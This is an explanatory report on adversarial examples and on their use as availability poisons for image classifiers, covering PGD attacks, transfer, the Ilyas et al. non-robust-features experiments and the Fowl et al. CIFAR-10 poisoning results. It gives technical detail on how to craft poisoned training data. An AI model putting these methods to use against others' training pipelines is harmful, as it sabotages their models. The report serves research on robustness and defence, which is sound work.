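# Adversarial examples used as training-data poison, and what this shows about adversarial examples

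## Attacks at test time and attacks at training time

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model, most often an image, with a small change computed to make the model misclassify it. A person looking at an altered photo of a panda still sees a panda, while the model classifies it as some other animal. For most of their history, adversarial examples were a test-time problem, in which an attacker feeds altered inputs to a trained model. In data poisoning, the attacker instead alters the data a model will train on, and the damage appears when people use the model.

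Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, combined the two kinds of attack. They turned every image in a training set into an adversarial example, kept every label correct, and trained new networks on the result. On clean test images, some of those networks did worse than random guessing. The reason is not obvious, because each altered picture of a dog still looks like a dog and is still labeled "dog". The changes also came from attacking a different network that had already been trained, while the new networks started from random parameters.

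Most experiments on this question use one of two image collections, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, such as dogs, ships and trucks. ImageNet has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

### The gradient with respect to the image

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable parameters, written together as $\theta$. Its input $x$ is the list of an image's pixel colour values, which for CIFAR-10 is 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). Its output is a probability for each class. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the output fits the correct label $y$. The usual cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to $y$, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

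Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters $\theta$ and moves them a small step against it, many thousands of times. An attacker can instead hold $\theta$ fixed and differentiate the loss with respect to the input $x$. The resulting gradient, $\nabla_x L$, has one entry for each colour value, and the sign of each entry shows whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss.

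Attacks on linear spam filters go back to 2004, according to a survey of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name "adversarial examples" and first demonstrated them on deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest change that made the network output it. Their results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, showed that the direction of a change matters much more than its size. Changes of about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

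Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple reason why the direction of a perturbation matters so much. In a linear model that computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average magnitude $m$, shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by $\epsilon m n$. With 3,072 inputs, weights of magnitude 0.01 and $\epsilon = 8/255$, the sum moves by about 0.96. If the same shifts have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the sum typically moves by about 0.017, some 55 times less. Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are linear enough for the same thing to happen. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from the observation that the original and perturbed images can look identical to a person.

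### Projected gradient descent

The attack that Goodfellow and colleagues derived takes a single step: add $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)$ to the image and stop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for taking many smaller steps instead. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), now the standard attack:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

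Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $\alpha$ is the step size. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the allowed perturbations, usually all those that change no colour value by more than the perturbation budget $\epsilon$. The projection $\Pi$ returns any value that has strayed over the budget to the nearest allowed value. (Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss. It descends on the loss with its sign reversed.)

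For example, a pixel's red value is 120 in the original image, on a scale of 0 to 255, and a budget of 8/255 lets it range from 112 to 128. Earlier steps have brought it to 127. The step size is 2/255, and the gradient entry for this value is 0.0004. Only the entry's sign matters, so the next step adds 2 and gives 129. This exceeds the limit by 1, so the projection lowers it to 128. If the entry were −0.0004, the step would give 125, which needs no correction. The same rule updates the image's other 3,071 values in the same step.

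A change of 8 in a pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255, is about 3% of the range and hard to see when spread over a photograph. For their CIFAR-10 experiments, Mądry and colleagues trained against an attack with this limit, which started from a random point within the limit and took seven steps of size 2. To check whether the starting point mattered, they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images. The runs ended at different points with very similar losses. This suggests that other gradient-based attacks will have trouble finding a much worse perturbation, though it doesn't prove that none exists.

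The attack above is untargeted, meaning that it raises the loss on the correct label without choosing which wrong label the model predicts. A targeted attack picks a wrong label $l$ and lowers $L(\theta, x, l)$, so the step subtracts the sign of the gradient of this loss. The difference matters more when the images are used as training data than at test time. Either attack produces an error at test time, but in training data a targeted attack lets the poisoner control which class each image moves towards.

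### Transfer

All of this requires the gradient of a particular model. An attacker without access to the target model can train a substitute, make a perturbation for it, and hope that the perturbation also works on the target. A perturbation transfers if it was made for one model and also works against another.

Szegedy and colleagues noticed from the start that adversarial examples transfer between networks. In one comparison, they perturbed MNIST images against a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, and a network with layers of 100 units misclassified 20.3% of them. It misclassified none of the images altered with random noise of larger average size. They were more surprised to find transfer between networks trained on separate halves of the data, since the two networks had no training image in common. The perturbations therefore can't be exploiting just an accident of one training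 run.

Transfer is partial, though, and depends on the target. Mądry and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist perturbations. Seven steps of PGD on the network itself cut its accuracy from 87.3% to 50.0%. Examples made on an independently trained copy cut it to 64.2%, and examples made on an ordinarily trained network cut it only to 86.0%. NIST lists the target's vulnerability and the complexity of the substitute model as two main factors in transfer, and says researchers are still trying to understand the fundamental reasons for it.

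Poisoning with adversarial examples also involves two models. The poisoner computes the perturbations against a crafting model that has already been trained, and a victim model then trains from scratch on the perturbed data. In the experiments of Fowl and colleagues, the poisoner doesn't know the victim's architecture, initial parameters or training routine. Poisoning requires more than ordinary transfer, because the perturbations must shape what the victim learns so that it misclassifies unperturbed test images.

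### Three kinds of poisoning

Attackers who poison training data have different aims. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, illustrates these aims with a street-sign classifier.

- In a targeted poisoning attack, the model learns to read one particular stop sign as a speed limit and handles nearly everything else correctly.
- In a backdoor attack, the model misreads any stop sign that bears a trigger, such as a small patch. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) points out that the attacker then needs access twice, to the training data and to the input at test time.
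- In an availability attack, the poisoner wants the model to be bad at its job in general, on clean inputs that nobody has touched.

This report is about the third. Papers differ on what to call it. Cinà and colleagues treat "indiscriminate" and "availability" poisoning as the same thing, while *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) uses "indiscriminate" only for attacks that may add new samples or perturb existing ones without limit.

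The crudest way to ruin a classifier is to mislabel part of its training data, but a person who checks the labels can find the errors. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) explain in *Better Safe Than Sorry* why this check fails when images are slightly perturbed but correctly labelled. An expert who inspects a poisoned image of a dog will confirm that it shows a dog, and the image will go back into the training set as harmful as before. Even if a detector could pick out the perturbed images, removing them would discard correctly labelled data, and if the poisoner had perturbed the whole set, nothing would remain to train on.

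Cinà and colleagues called perturbing the whole training set a very demanding setting for an attacker, since people often gather training data from many sources and an outsider would struggle to control most of it. They left open whether such attacks could seriously damage deep networks in practice. It is more natural to assume that the attacker can perturb the whole set when the attacker owns the data. Fowl and colleagues imagine a social media company that perturbs its users' photographs before publishing them, so that scraped copies are useless for training.

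### The two-level problem

Stated exactly, an availability attack looks for a perturbation $\delta_i$ of each training image $x_i$, within the budget, that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[L\left(\theta^*(\delta), x, y\right)\right] \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\delta) \in \arg\min_\theta \sum_i L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

The right-hand part is the victim's training, which looks for parameters with a low loss on the perturbed images. The poisoner wants those same parameters to have a high loss on clean data from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which is the left-hand part. The victim's optimisation is nested inside the poisoner's, so to improve the perturbations by gradient ascent, the poisoner must know how the trained parameters would change if a pixel of a training image changed.

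For some models the answer has a closed form. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, worked it out for support vector machines, which separate two classes with as wide a margin as the data permit. Training such a machine is a convex problem, and its solution satisfies a known set of equations, $g(\theta^*, x_c) = 0$, where $x_c$ is a training point that the attacker controls. The points on the margin, the points that violate it and the points safely beyond it enter these equations differently. As long as a tiny move of $x_c$ shifts no point from one group to another, the equations keep holding, and differentiating them gives the response of the solution:

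$$\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial x_c} = -\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_c}$$

The chain rule then gives the gradient of the loss on held-out data with respect to the attack point. The algorithm moves the point a small step along that gradient, updates the solution, and repeats until the loss stops rising.

Biggio and colleagues tried this on pairs of MNIST digits, with 100 training images per run. In their example runs, adding one point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack began with a copy of a mislabelled digit, such as a 7 labelled as a 1, and then changed the image. Over the run, the bottom of the 7 straightened until it resembled a 1. A single point has unusually strong influence in a very small training set, so these figures are weak evidence about larger ones. The results do show that the two-level problem can be solved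 when the inner solution has such a simple description.

A deep network has no such description. Its parameters result from a long sequence of gradient steps, all using the perturbed images, so differentiating them with respect to the perturbations means running the chain rule backwards through every step. With 50,000 images, batches of 128 and 100 passes over the data, there are about 39,000 training steps, and the whole calculation gives only one update to the perturbations. The poisoner would then have to train the network again. Researchers have tried to shorten the calculation by differentiating through only a few steps, but Fowl and colleagues note that the inventors of one such method found it ineffective against deep networks. Fowl and colleagues instead dropped the inner problem and attacked one fixed, already trained network.

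### Adversarial training

Training on adversarial examples has an older and better-known use, as a defence. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current network, then updates the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images with their correct labels. On CIFAR-10, this produced the network mentioned above, with 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% against twenty steps of PGD. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training, so the gain in robustness came with a loss of 7.9 percentage points in clean accuracy.

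Adversarial training and adversarial poisoning both train a network on correctly labelled adversarial examples, but the first produces a usable classifier and the second can produce one that is worse than chance. The results differ because of when the perturbations are made. Adversarial training recomputes them as the network changes. If the network comes to rely on a faint pattern, the next round of PGD reverses or removes that pattern, so relying on it no longer lowers the loss. Only patterns that survive every perturbation within the budget keep the loss low. A poisoner computes the perturbations once, against a separate model, and each image keeps the same perturbation in every pass over the data. The victim network can therefore lower its training loss by fitting those exact images. Nothing in the training requires it to classify nearby images correctly, and these include the clean originals.

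Recomputing the perturbations isn't enough if they lack variety. Mądry and colleagues also trained networks on one-step attack examples that were regenerated throughout training. When the perturbation budget was large, the networks overfitted to this narrow set of perturbations, did poorly on natural images and had no resistance to PGD.

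## Classifiers trained only on mislabelled adversarial examples

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trained networks only on adversarial examples with wrong labels, two years before Fowl and colleagues poisoned networks with correctly labelled ones. To a person, nearly every image in such a training set looks mislabelled. A picture of a dog is labelled "frog", for example, and the intended link between the image and its label is a small perturbation. The trained networks still classified many clean test images correctly.

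At the time, many researchers regarded adversarial examples as aberrations caused by the huge number of input dimensions or by overfitting to a finite training set. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain in *Discussion and Author Responses* what that view predicts for a classifier trained only on mislabelled adversarial examples. Suppose a network relies heavily on a pattern that has no connection with the class in new images, so an attacker can fool it by adding the pattern to an image. A second network trained on the altered images would also learn to rely on the pattern, and would do no better than guessing on clean test images. If the added pattern does predict the class in natural images, the second network should do better than guessing on clean images.

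### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = −1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. It might measure how furry an animal is, or be a weighted sum of colour values that no person would notice. They rescale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data, so that different features are on the same scale.

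A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right]\ \ge\ \rho$$

A useful feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. A feature with the signs reversed becomes useful when multiplied by −1.

A useful feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ f(x+\delta)\,y\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma$$

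Here "inf" is the lowest value that any perturbation $\delta$ within the budget can produce. For each image, the attacker picks the perturbation that most reduces the feature's agreement with the label, and the average agreement must still be positive. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second. It predicts the class on clean images, but an attacker can cancel or reverse its connection with the label.

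A feature can predict the label almost perfectly and still be non-robust. Suppose that each of an image's 3,072 colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1, is on average 0.005 above the overall mean in one class and 0.005 below it in the other. Each value also varies independently at random, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single value is then almost no help in telling the classes apart, but the sum of all the values gives the right class for 99.7% of images, because the small differences add up while the random variation mostly cancels. After rescaling, this sum has a usefulness of 0.94. If an attacker shifts every value by about 0.009 against the class, the average difference of 0.005 from the overall mean becomes a difference of 0.004 in the wrong direction, and the feature's agreement with the label drops to −0.76. If each class had instead averaged 0.05 from the overall mean, the same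 attack would have left a difference of 0.041, and the feature would have had a robust usefulness of 0.82.

In this framework, a classifier predicts the sign of a weighted sum of its features, using weights learned in training. Ordinary training rewards features only for how useful they are in predicting the class, so it does not favour robust ones. It treats a tail or a pair of ears the same as an invisible pattern that predicts the class equally well. Adversarial training, by contrast, penalises a classifier for relying on features that an attacker can reverse.

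### Building the relabelled training set

The definitions are easy to state, but nobody can list the features of a deep network's training data and sort them by hand. Ilyas and colleagues therefore used adversarial perturbations to change the non-robust features while leaving the robust ones mostly alone. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the clean training set.
2. Take a training image $x$ of class $y$ and choose a target class $t$.
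3. Run targeted PGD against the trained network, looking for the image within the budget that has the lowest loss for class $t$:
$$x_{adv} = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_2\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x', t)$$
4. Store the perturbed image with the label $t$ and throw away the original label.
5. Train a new network on these pairs only, and test it on the original test images with their correct labels.

The budget here limits the $L_2$ norm of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, rather than the largest change to any one colour value. For CIFAR-10, with colour values between 0 and 1, the limit is 0.5, and PGD takes 100 steps of length 0.1. Spread evenly over the image, a perturbation of norm 0.5 changes each value by about 0.009, or 2.3 on the scale from 0 to 255. The attack in the worked example has exactly this size. A change of 8/255 to every value has an $L_2$ norm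 of 1.74, more than three times the limit.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment on a reduced version of ImageNet, with a budget of 3. Because robust networks are hard to train on the full dataset, they kept only the photographs from nine broad groups: dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects.

### Random targets and fixed targets

In one of the experiment's two versions, each image gets a target class drawn uniformly at random from all the classes. Pictures of each class, such as dogs, are then spread evenly over all the labels, so features like fur, ears and wheels have no connection with the labels. A network trained on these images can learn to classify clean images only from what the perturbations add.

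In the fixed version, the source class determines the target. Class $y$ always becomes class $y+1$, and the last class becomes the first. In CIFAR-10's usual numbering, every dog gets the label "frog" and every frog gets the label "horse". Visible features now predict the training labels, but they predict the wrong class at test time. A network that learns to label dog shapes as frogs will fit the training set and then misclassify clean dogs as frogs.

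The random version therefore tests whether a network can learn from the perturbations when it has nothing else to learn from. The fixed version is harder because it tests whether a network will learn from them even when an easily visible cue points to a different label.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
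| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing gives 10% on CIFAR-10, so both results there are far above chance. The restricted ImageNet results are harder to interpret because the dog group covers 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes that remain. If each class supplies equally many test images, a classifier that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. Training on the relabelled data does not reward this strategy, though, because the random targets are uniform and the fixed targets move all the dogs to another label.

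The search for good training settings could also have tuned the networks to the CIFAR-10 test set. To check for this, Ilyas and colleagues tested them on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers had collected. The random-target network scored 55% and the fixed-target network 44%.

### What the fixed-target network learned

In the fixed-target training data, the label "frog" went with both the visible shape of a dog and a perturbation that made the first network classify the image as a frog. These two cues predict different labels for a clean picture of a dog. If the new network learned the visible shape, it should classify the picture as a frog. If it learned the non-robust cue in the perturbation, it should detect the faint patterns that normally accompany dogs and classify the picture as a dog.

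Ilyas and colleagues found that the network's prediction matched the true class for 43.7% of clean test images and the shifted class for 16.2%. The network had learned more from the invisible cue than from the visible one, although both were available in training.

They then repeated the construction but computed the perturbations against an adversarially trained network. Such a network relies mainly on robust features, and perturbations of this size seldom change its predictions, so the perturbed images should contain few non-robust features of the target class. In the fixed-target version, the network trained on these images predicted the true class for only 5.8% of clean images and the shifted class for 65.5%, as one would expect if it had learned the visible cue. The images and labels were otherwise the same, so the earlier preference for the true class must have come from the content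 of the ordinary network's perturbations, not from training on shifted labels itself.

The control gave a less clear result with random targets. A classifier trained on examples perturbed against the robust network still reached 25.2% accuracy, well above the 10% expected from guessing. If those perturbations contain few non-robust features, some of this accuracy must come from something else.

### How much comes from robust features

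Goh (2019) identified and measured such a source in *Robust Feature Leakage*. A small perturbation can push a dog's visible features slightly toward a frog's, though it can't turn them into a frog's. When the labels are random, this slight push is the only visible signal, and a new network might learn from it.

Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robust feature, which equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs and which an attack can move by only 0.1. With random labels, half the images labelled "cat" show cats, whose value the attack raises to 1.1, and half show dogs, whose value it raises to −0.9. The average is therefore 0.1 for the label "cat" and, by symmetry, −0.1 for "dog". A network can pick up this weak correlation, which has the right sign for clean images. With fixed targets, every cat is labelled "dog" and has a value of 0.9, while every dog is labelled "cat" and has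 a value of −0.9. This correlation is strong and has the wrong sign, so a network that learned it would misclassify clean images.

To measure the leakage in the actual data, Goh first trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10. This gave him ten features, one weighted sum of colour values for each class. An exact formula gives the worst effect that a perturbation of a given size can have on a linear feature, so he could prove that these features were robust to perturbations of $L_2$ norm up to 0.25. He then trained a new linear classifier on each relabelled set, using only these ten features, and tested it on clean images.

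With random targets, the linear classifier scored 23.5%. Goh compares this with 88%, but that is the result for restricted ImageNet, and the matching figure for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%. Guessing gives 10%, so the robust features provide 13.5 of the 53.3 percentage points above chance, or about a quarter. This is a lower bound, since non-linear robust features could leak more. With fixed targets, the linear classifier scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing and shows no useful leakage. The 43.7% result with fixed targets is therefore stronger evidence than the 63.3% with random targets. It is harder to explain without non-robust features, because the visible features misled the classifier instead of helping it. Engstrom and colleagues accept the concern about random targets and say it was one of their main reasons for building the fixed-target set.

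### Later replications

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer et al., 2019) reports that two of the original paper's commentators, including Goh, were sceptical but reproduced the effect after independently rebuilding the relabelled datasets. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna et al., 2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments. Accuracy was 62.0% with random targets, close to the original result, and 33.4% with fixed targets, about ten points below the original but still over three times chance.

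The effect also appears in medical images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the random-target version on five collections of small medical images, changing each pixel value by at most 4/255. Networks trained on the relabelled images beat chance on all five. Their accuracy, averaged over classes so that a common class doesn't dominate, was 59.24% on tissue images (chance is 11%) and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia (chance is 50%). Since the targets were random, leakage of robust features could account for part of these scores.

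Mouton and colleagues also found a limit to how useful non-robust features are. They tested the networks on copies of the test images with blur, noise, altered contrast and similar damage. On most of the collections, the networks trained on relabelled images fell to just above chance. Ordinary networks' scores also fell. On the tissue images, an ordinary network dropped from 88.55% on undamaged images to 24.89% on damaged ones, while an adversarially trained network dropped from 76.08% to 45.78%. In the formal definition, "useful" means useful on images from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, so a feature can meet the definition and still help little on images from a slightly different source. According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), Li and colleagues argued in 2023 that non-robust features are shortcuts that help only in supervised training, where a network learns from labels.

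People also disagree about how to describe the original result. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, treats it as a special case of a network learning from another model's errors.

### A gap in the formal definition

The experiments support the idea of non-robust features better than they support the formula for them. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed why with linear features, $f(x) = a^{\top}x/\|a\|_\Sigma$, where $\|a\|_\Sigma$ is the standard deviation of $a^{\top}x$ over the data. Their robust usefulness splits into two terms:

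$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[y f(x)\right]\ -\ \epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The first term is the feature's ordinary usefulness. The second is the furthest an attack can move the feature. For an $L_2$ budget, $\|a\|_*$ is the length of $a$. In the example above, the terms are 0.94 and 1.70, and the difference is −0.76.

Goh looked for features with a large first term and a larger second term in CIFAR-10's pictures of trucks and frogs. He found no obvious candidates among the main directions in which those pictures vary, because fine-grained patterns were easier to disturb but also less useful. He could build candidates by combining directions in two ways. One was to add up many fragile patterns that are each nearly useless, as in the worked example. This is close to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

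The other was to mix a useful robust feature with a fragile feature unrelated to the class. For example, suppose the robust feature $r$ always equals the label and attacks barely move it, while an attack can move the unrelated feature $u$ by 2. The mixture $f = 0.8r + 0.6u$ has variance 1 and a usefulness of 0.8. Under attack, its agreement with the label falls to $0.8 - 0.6\times 2 = -0.4$. The definition therefore counts $f$ as a useful, non-robust feature, even though all its usefulness comes from $r$ and the attack works by moving $u$.

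Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition admits such mixtures but argue that the fixed-target experiment rules them out as an explanation. Suppose the first network had relied only on features like $f$. The attack would have changed $u$ and left $r$ pointing to the source class. A new network would then have learned to associate $r$ with the wrong label and failed on clean images. It didn't fail, so at least some of the fragile patterns must be predictive on their own. Goh agreed that the experiment distinguishes the two cases, found this surprising, and said that finding a definition that also distinguishes them is an open problem.

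### A training set with the non-robust features taken out

If ordinary networks are vulnerable because they learn non-robust features, then ordinary training on data without those features should produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with a dataset they call "robustified".

They started from an adversarially trained network. Its second-to-last layer outputs a list of numbers, $g(x)$, and the last layer classifies the image from these alone, so $g(x)$ contains all the features that the network uses. For each training image $x$, they drew another training image at random, without regard to its class, and changed it by gradient descent until its features were close to those of $x$:

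$$\min_{x_r}\ \|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2$$

The resulting image $x_r$ received the label of $x$. Features that the robust network doesn't use should still have the values they had in the random starting image, so they should have no connection with the label. This assumes that the gradient steps leave those features unchanged. A second set, built in the same way from an ordinary network's features, served as a control.

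| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean images | Attack with $L_2$ budget 0.25 | Attack with $L_2$ budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Classifiers trained in the ordinary way on the robustified images gained much of the robustness they otherwise lack, while those trained on the control images gained none. Vulnerability to adversarial examples therefore depends on the data as well as on the architecture and the training method. Engstrom and colleagues say they don't claim that it depends on the data alone.

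Robustified training falls well short of adversarial training, though, and the gap widens under stronger attacks. When Crawford and colleagues attacked a network trained on their own robustified set, changing each colour value by at most 8/255, its accuracy fell to 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They then used the first network's features to build another dataset by the same procedure. The new images looked much like their random starting images, as they do when the features come from an ordinary network, so the network had gone back to relying on non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues suggest that robust features are partly made up of non-robust ones, so a dataset can't supply robust features without also supplying non-robust ones. If so, the robustified set reduces what a network can gain from non-robust features but doesn't remove them.

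### Why perturbations transfer

The feature account offers a reason why adversarial examples transfer even between networks trained on separate halves of the data. Both halves come from the same distribution, so the same non-robust features predict the class in both. The two networks are therefore likely to learn many of the same features, and a perturbation that reverses those features for one network also reverses them for the other.

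Ilyas and colleagues made a fixed-target training set with a ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, and trained five architectures on it. An architecture that scores well on clean images after this training must be good at learning the non-robust features that the ResNet-50 uses. If the account is right, the same architecture, when trained normally, should also be easier to fool with adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50. The results followed this pattern, even when an attack counted as successful only if the second network gave the wrong answer that the attacker had chosen.

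Five architectures and one source network are a small sample, and an architecture that resembles a ResNet-50 in some other respect might do well on both measures for that reason. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) made adversarial examples designed not to transfer and found that networks trained on them couldn't learn to classify clean images. Engstrom and colleagues added this dataset to their comparison, and it fell on the same trend line as the five architectures.

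## Adversarial examples as poison on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Ilyas and colleagues labeled each adversarial example with the class its perturbation targeted, and networks trained on these examples still classified many clean images correctly. Fowl and colleagues kept the original labels and allowed larger perturbations. A network trained on their CIFAR-10 images classified only 6.25% of the clean test images correctly, which is worse than random guessing.

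### One fixed model instead of the victim

In place of the two-level problem, Fowl and colleagues solved a much simpler one:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \sum_i L(\theta^*, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

The poisoner trains the crafting model on clean data and then keeps its parameters $\theta^*$ fixed, so there is no training run to differentiate through. The poisoner now computes the loss on the perturbed training images instead of clean test images.

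Replacing the clean test images changes the goal. The exact problem is to find data that make a newly trained network fail on clean images, while the simpler one is to find images on which an already trained network fails. The simpler formula includes neither the victim nor its test images, so it does not rule out images that give a high sum and fool the crafting model completely but are harmless to train on. The case for loss maximisation therefore rests on experiments. Fowl (2022) recalls in a doctoral thesis, *Analysis of Data Security Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning*, that researchers had believed it to be a poor choice for availability attacks.

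The poisoner can attack the images one at a time, because each image's perturbation appears only in that image's term of the sum. This makes poisoning faster and more flexible. For example, a social media company could perturb each photograph on the day a user uploads it. Fowl contrasts this with error-minimising noise, which is made by updating a network and the perturbations in turn and requires the whole training set at once.

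### Untargeted and class-targeted attacks

The formula above is the untargeted version of the attack. Fowl and colleagues also tried a class-targeted version:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \sum_i L(\theta^*, x_i+\delta_i, g(y_i))$$

The function $g$ assigns each class a target class. It is a permutation with no fixed points, so no two classes share a target and no class is its own target. The fixed-target rule of Ilyas and colleagues is one such permutation.

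Suppose the crafting model assigns a clean picture of a dog probabilities of 0.90 for "dog", 0.08 for "cat" and 0.02 for "frog". The loss on the correct label is $-\ln 0.90$, or about 0.11. The untargeted attack changes the picture to raise this loss, which any fall in the probability of "dog" will do. The model will often end up classifying the picture as a cat, because that is the nearest alternative. If $g$ maps dogs to frogs, the class-targeted attack changes the picture to lower the loss on "frog", which starts at $-\ln 0.02$, or about 3.9. The only way to lower that loss is to raise the probability of "frog", even though "cat" is the nearer alternative.

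The training label is "dog" in either case. The attacker uses the target class $g(y_i)$ only to compute the perturbation and does not include it in the victim's training data.

Fowl and colleagues share credit for the class-targeted idea. Nakkiran independently suggested in 2019 that such perturbations would make strong poison, and a concurrent paper also tested them.

### What the poisoner knows and does

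The poisoner needs the clean data for the crafting model but knows nothing about the victim's architecture or training. Fowl and colleagues also poisoned smaller shares of the data, but in their main results the poisoner perturbs every training image.

The perturbations for the main CIFAR-10 result came from 250 steps of PGD against a ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network with 18 layers. This is a long attack, as Ilyas and colleagues used 100 steps for their relabelled sets. Each colour value could change by at most 8/255.

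The attack had one further ingredient, which Fowl and colleagues took from work on targeted poisoning. People who train image classifiers usually shift, crop or mirror each image at random every time the network sees it. This is data augmentation, and it gives the network more variety than the stored images contain. A perturbation that works only at exact pixel positions could lose its effect when the image moves. During the attack, Fowl and colleagues therefore applied random changes $T$ of this kind to the perturbed image and computed the gradient of

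$$L(\theta^*, T(x_i+\delta_i), y_i)$$

with respect to the perturbation $\delta_i$. Mirroring an image, for example, moves a colour value from the left edge to the right edge, so the gradient for that value has to travel back to the left edge before the attack uses it. The chain rule takes care of this as long as $T$ is differentiable, hence the name "differentiable data augmentation". Over many steps, the attack favours perturbations that raise the loss across many shifted and mirrored versions of the image.

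With 50,000 images, 250 steps require 12.5 million image gradients, or 250 passes over the data. The exact two-level calculation, with 100 passes for each update, would need at least a hundred times as many gradients. The simpler attack still takes substantial compute. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022), which proposes a way to poison data without a crafting model, puts the time needed to make the main CIFAR-10 poison at roughly six hours on four GPUs.

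### Results on CIFAR-10

A ResNet-18 trained on clean images reached 94.56% accuracy on the test set. The same architecture reached 90.52% when trained on images with random noise within the same budget, and 6.25% when trained on the adversarial examples. Noise of this size therefore lowers accuracy by about four percentage points when its direction is random and by about 88 points when PGD chooses the direction. Random noise also moves images outside the range of natural images, yet a network trained on noisy images still classifies clean ones well. This is evidence against the explanation, which many researchers had supposed to be true, that adversarial examples confuse networks simply by lying outside that range.

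The poisoned network's accuracy of 6.25% is too far below chance to be bad luck. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images in ten equally common classes, so random guessing would get about 1,000 right, with a standard deviation of 30. The poisoned network got about 625 right, more than twelve standard deviations fewer. It must have learned something about the images that leads it away from the correct class.

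The poison also works on victims whose architecture differs from the crafting model's. In *Adversarial Examples Make Stronger Poisons*, an earlier workshop version of the paper, Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained five architectures on poison made with a ResNet-18. MobileNetV2 reached 6.11% accuracy, GoogLeNet 7.03%, DenseNet-121 7.16% and VGG19 10.98%, with all reported uncertainties below 0.3 percentage points. Four of the five networks did worse than the 10% expected from guessing, and VGG19 did about one point better. In this experiment, changing the victim's architecture raised its accuracy by less than five points.

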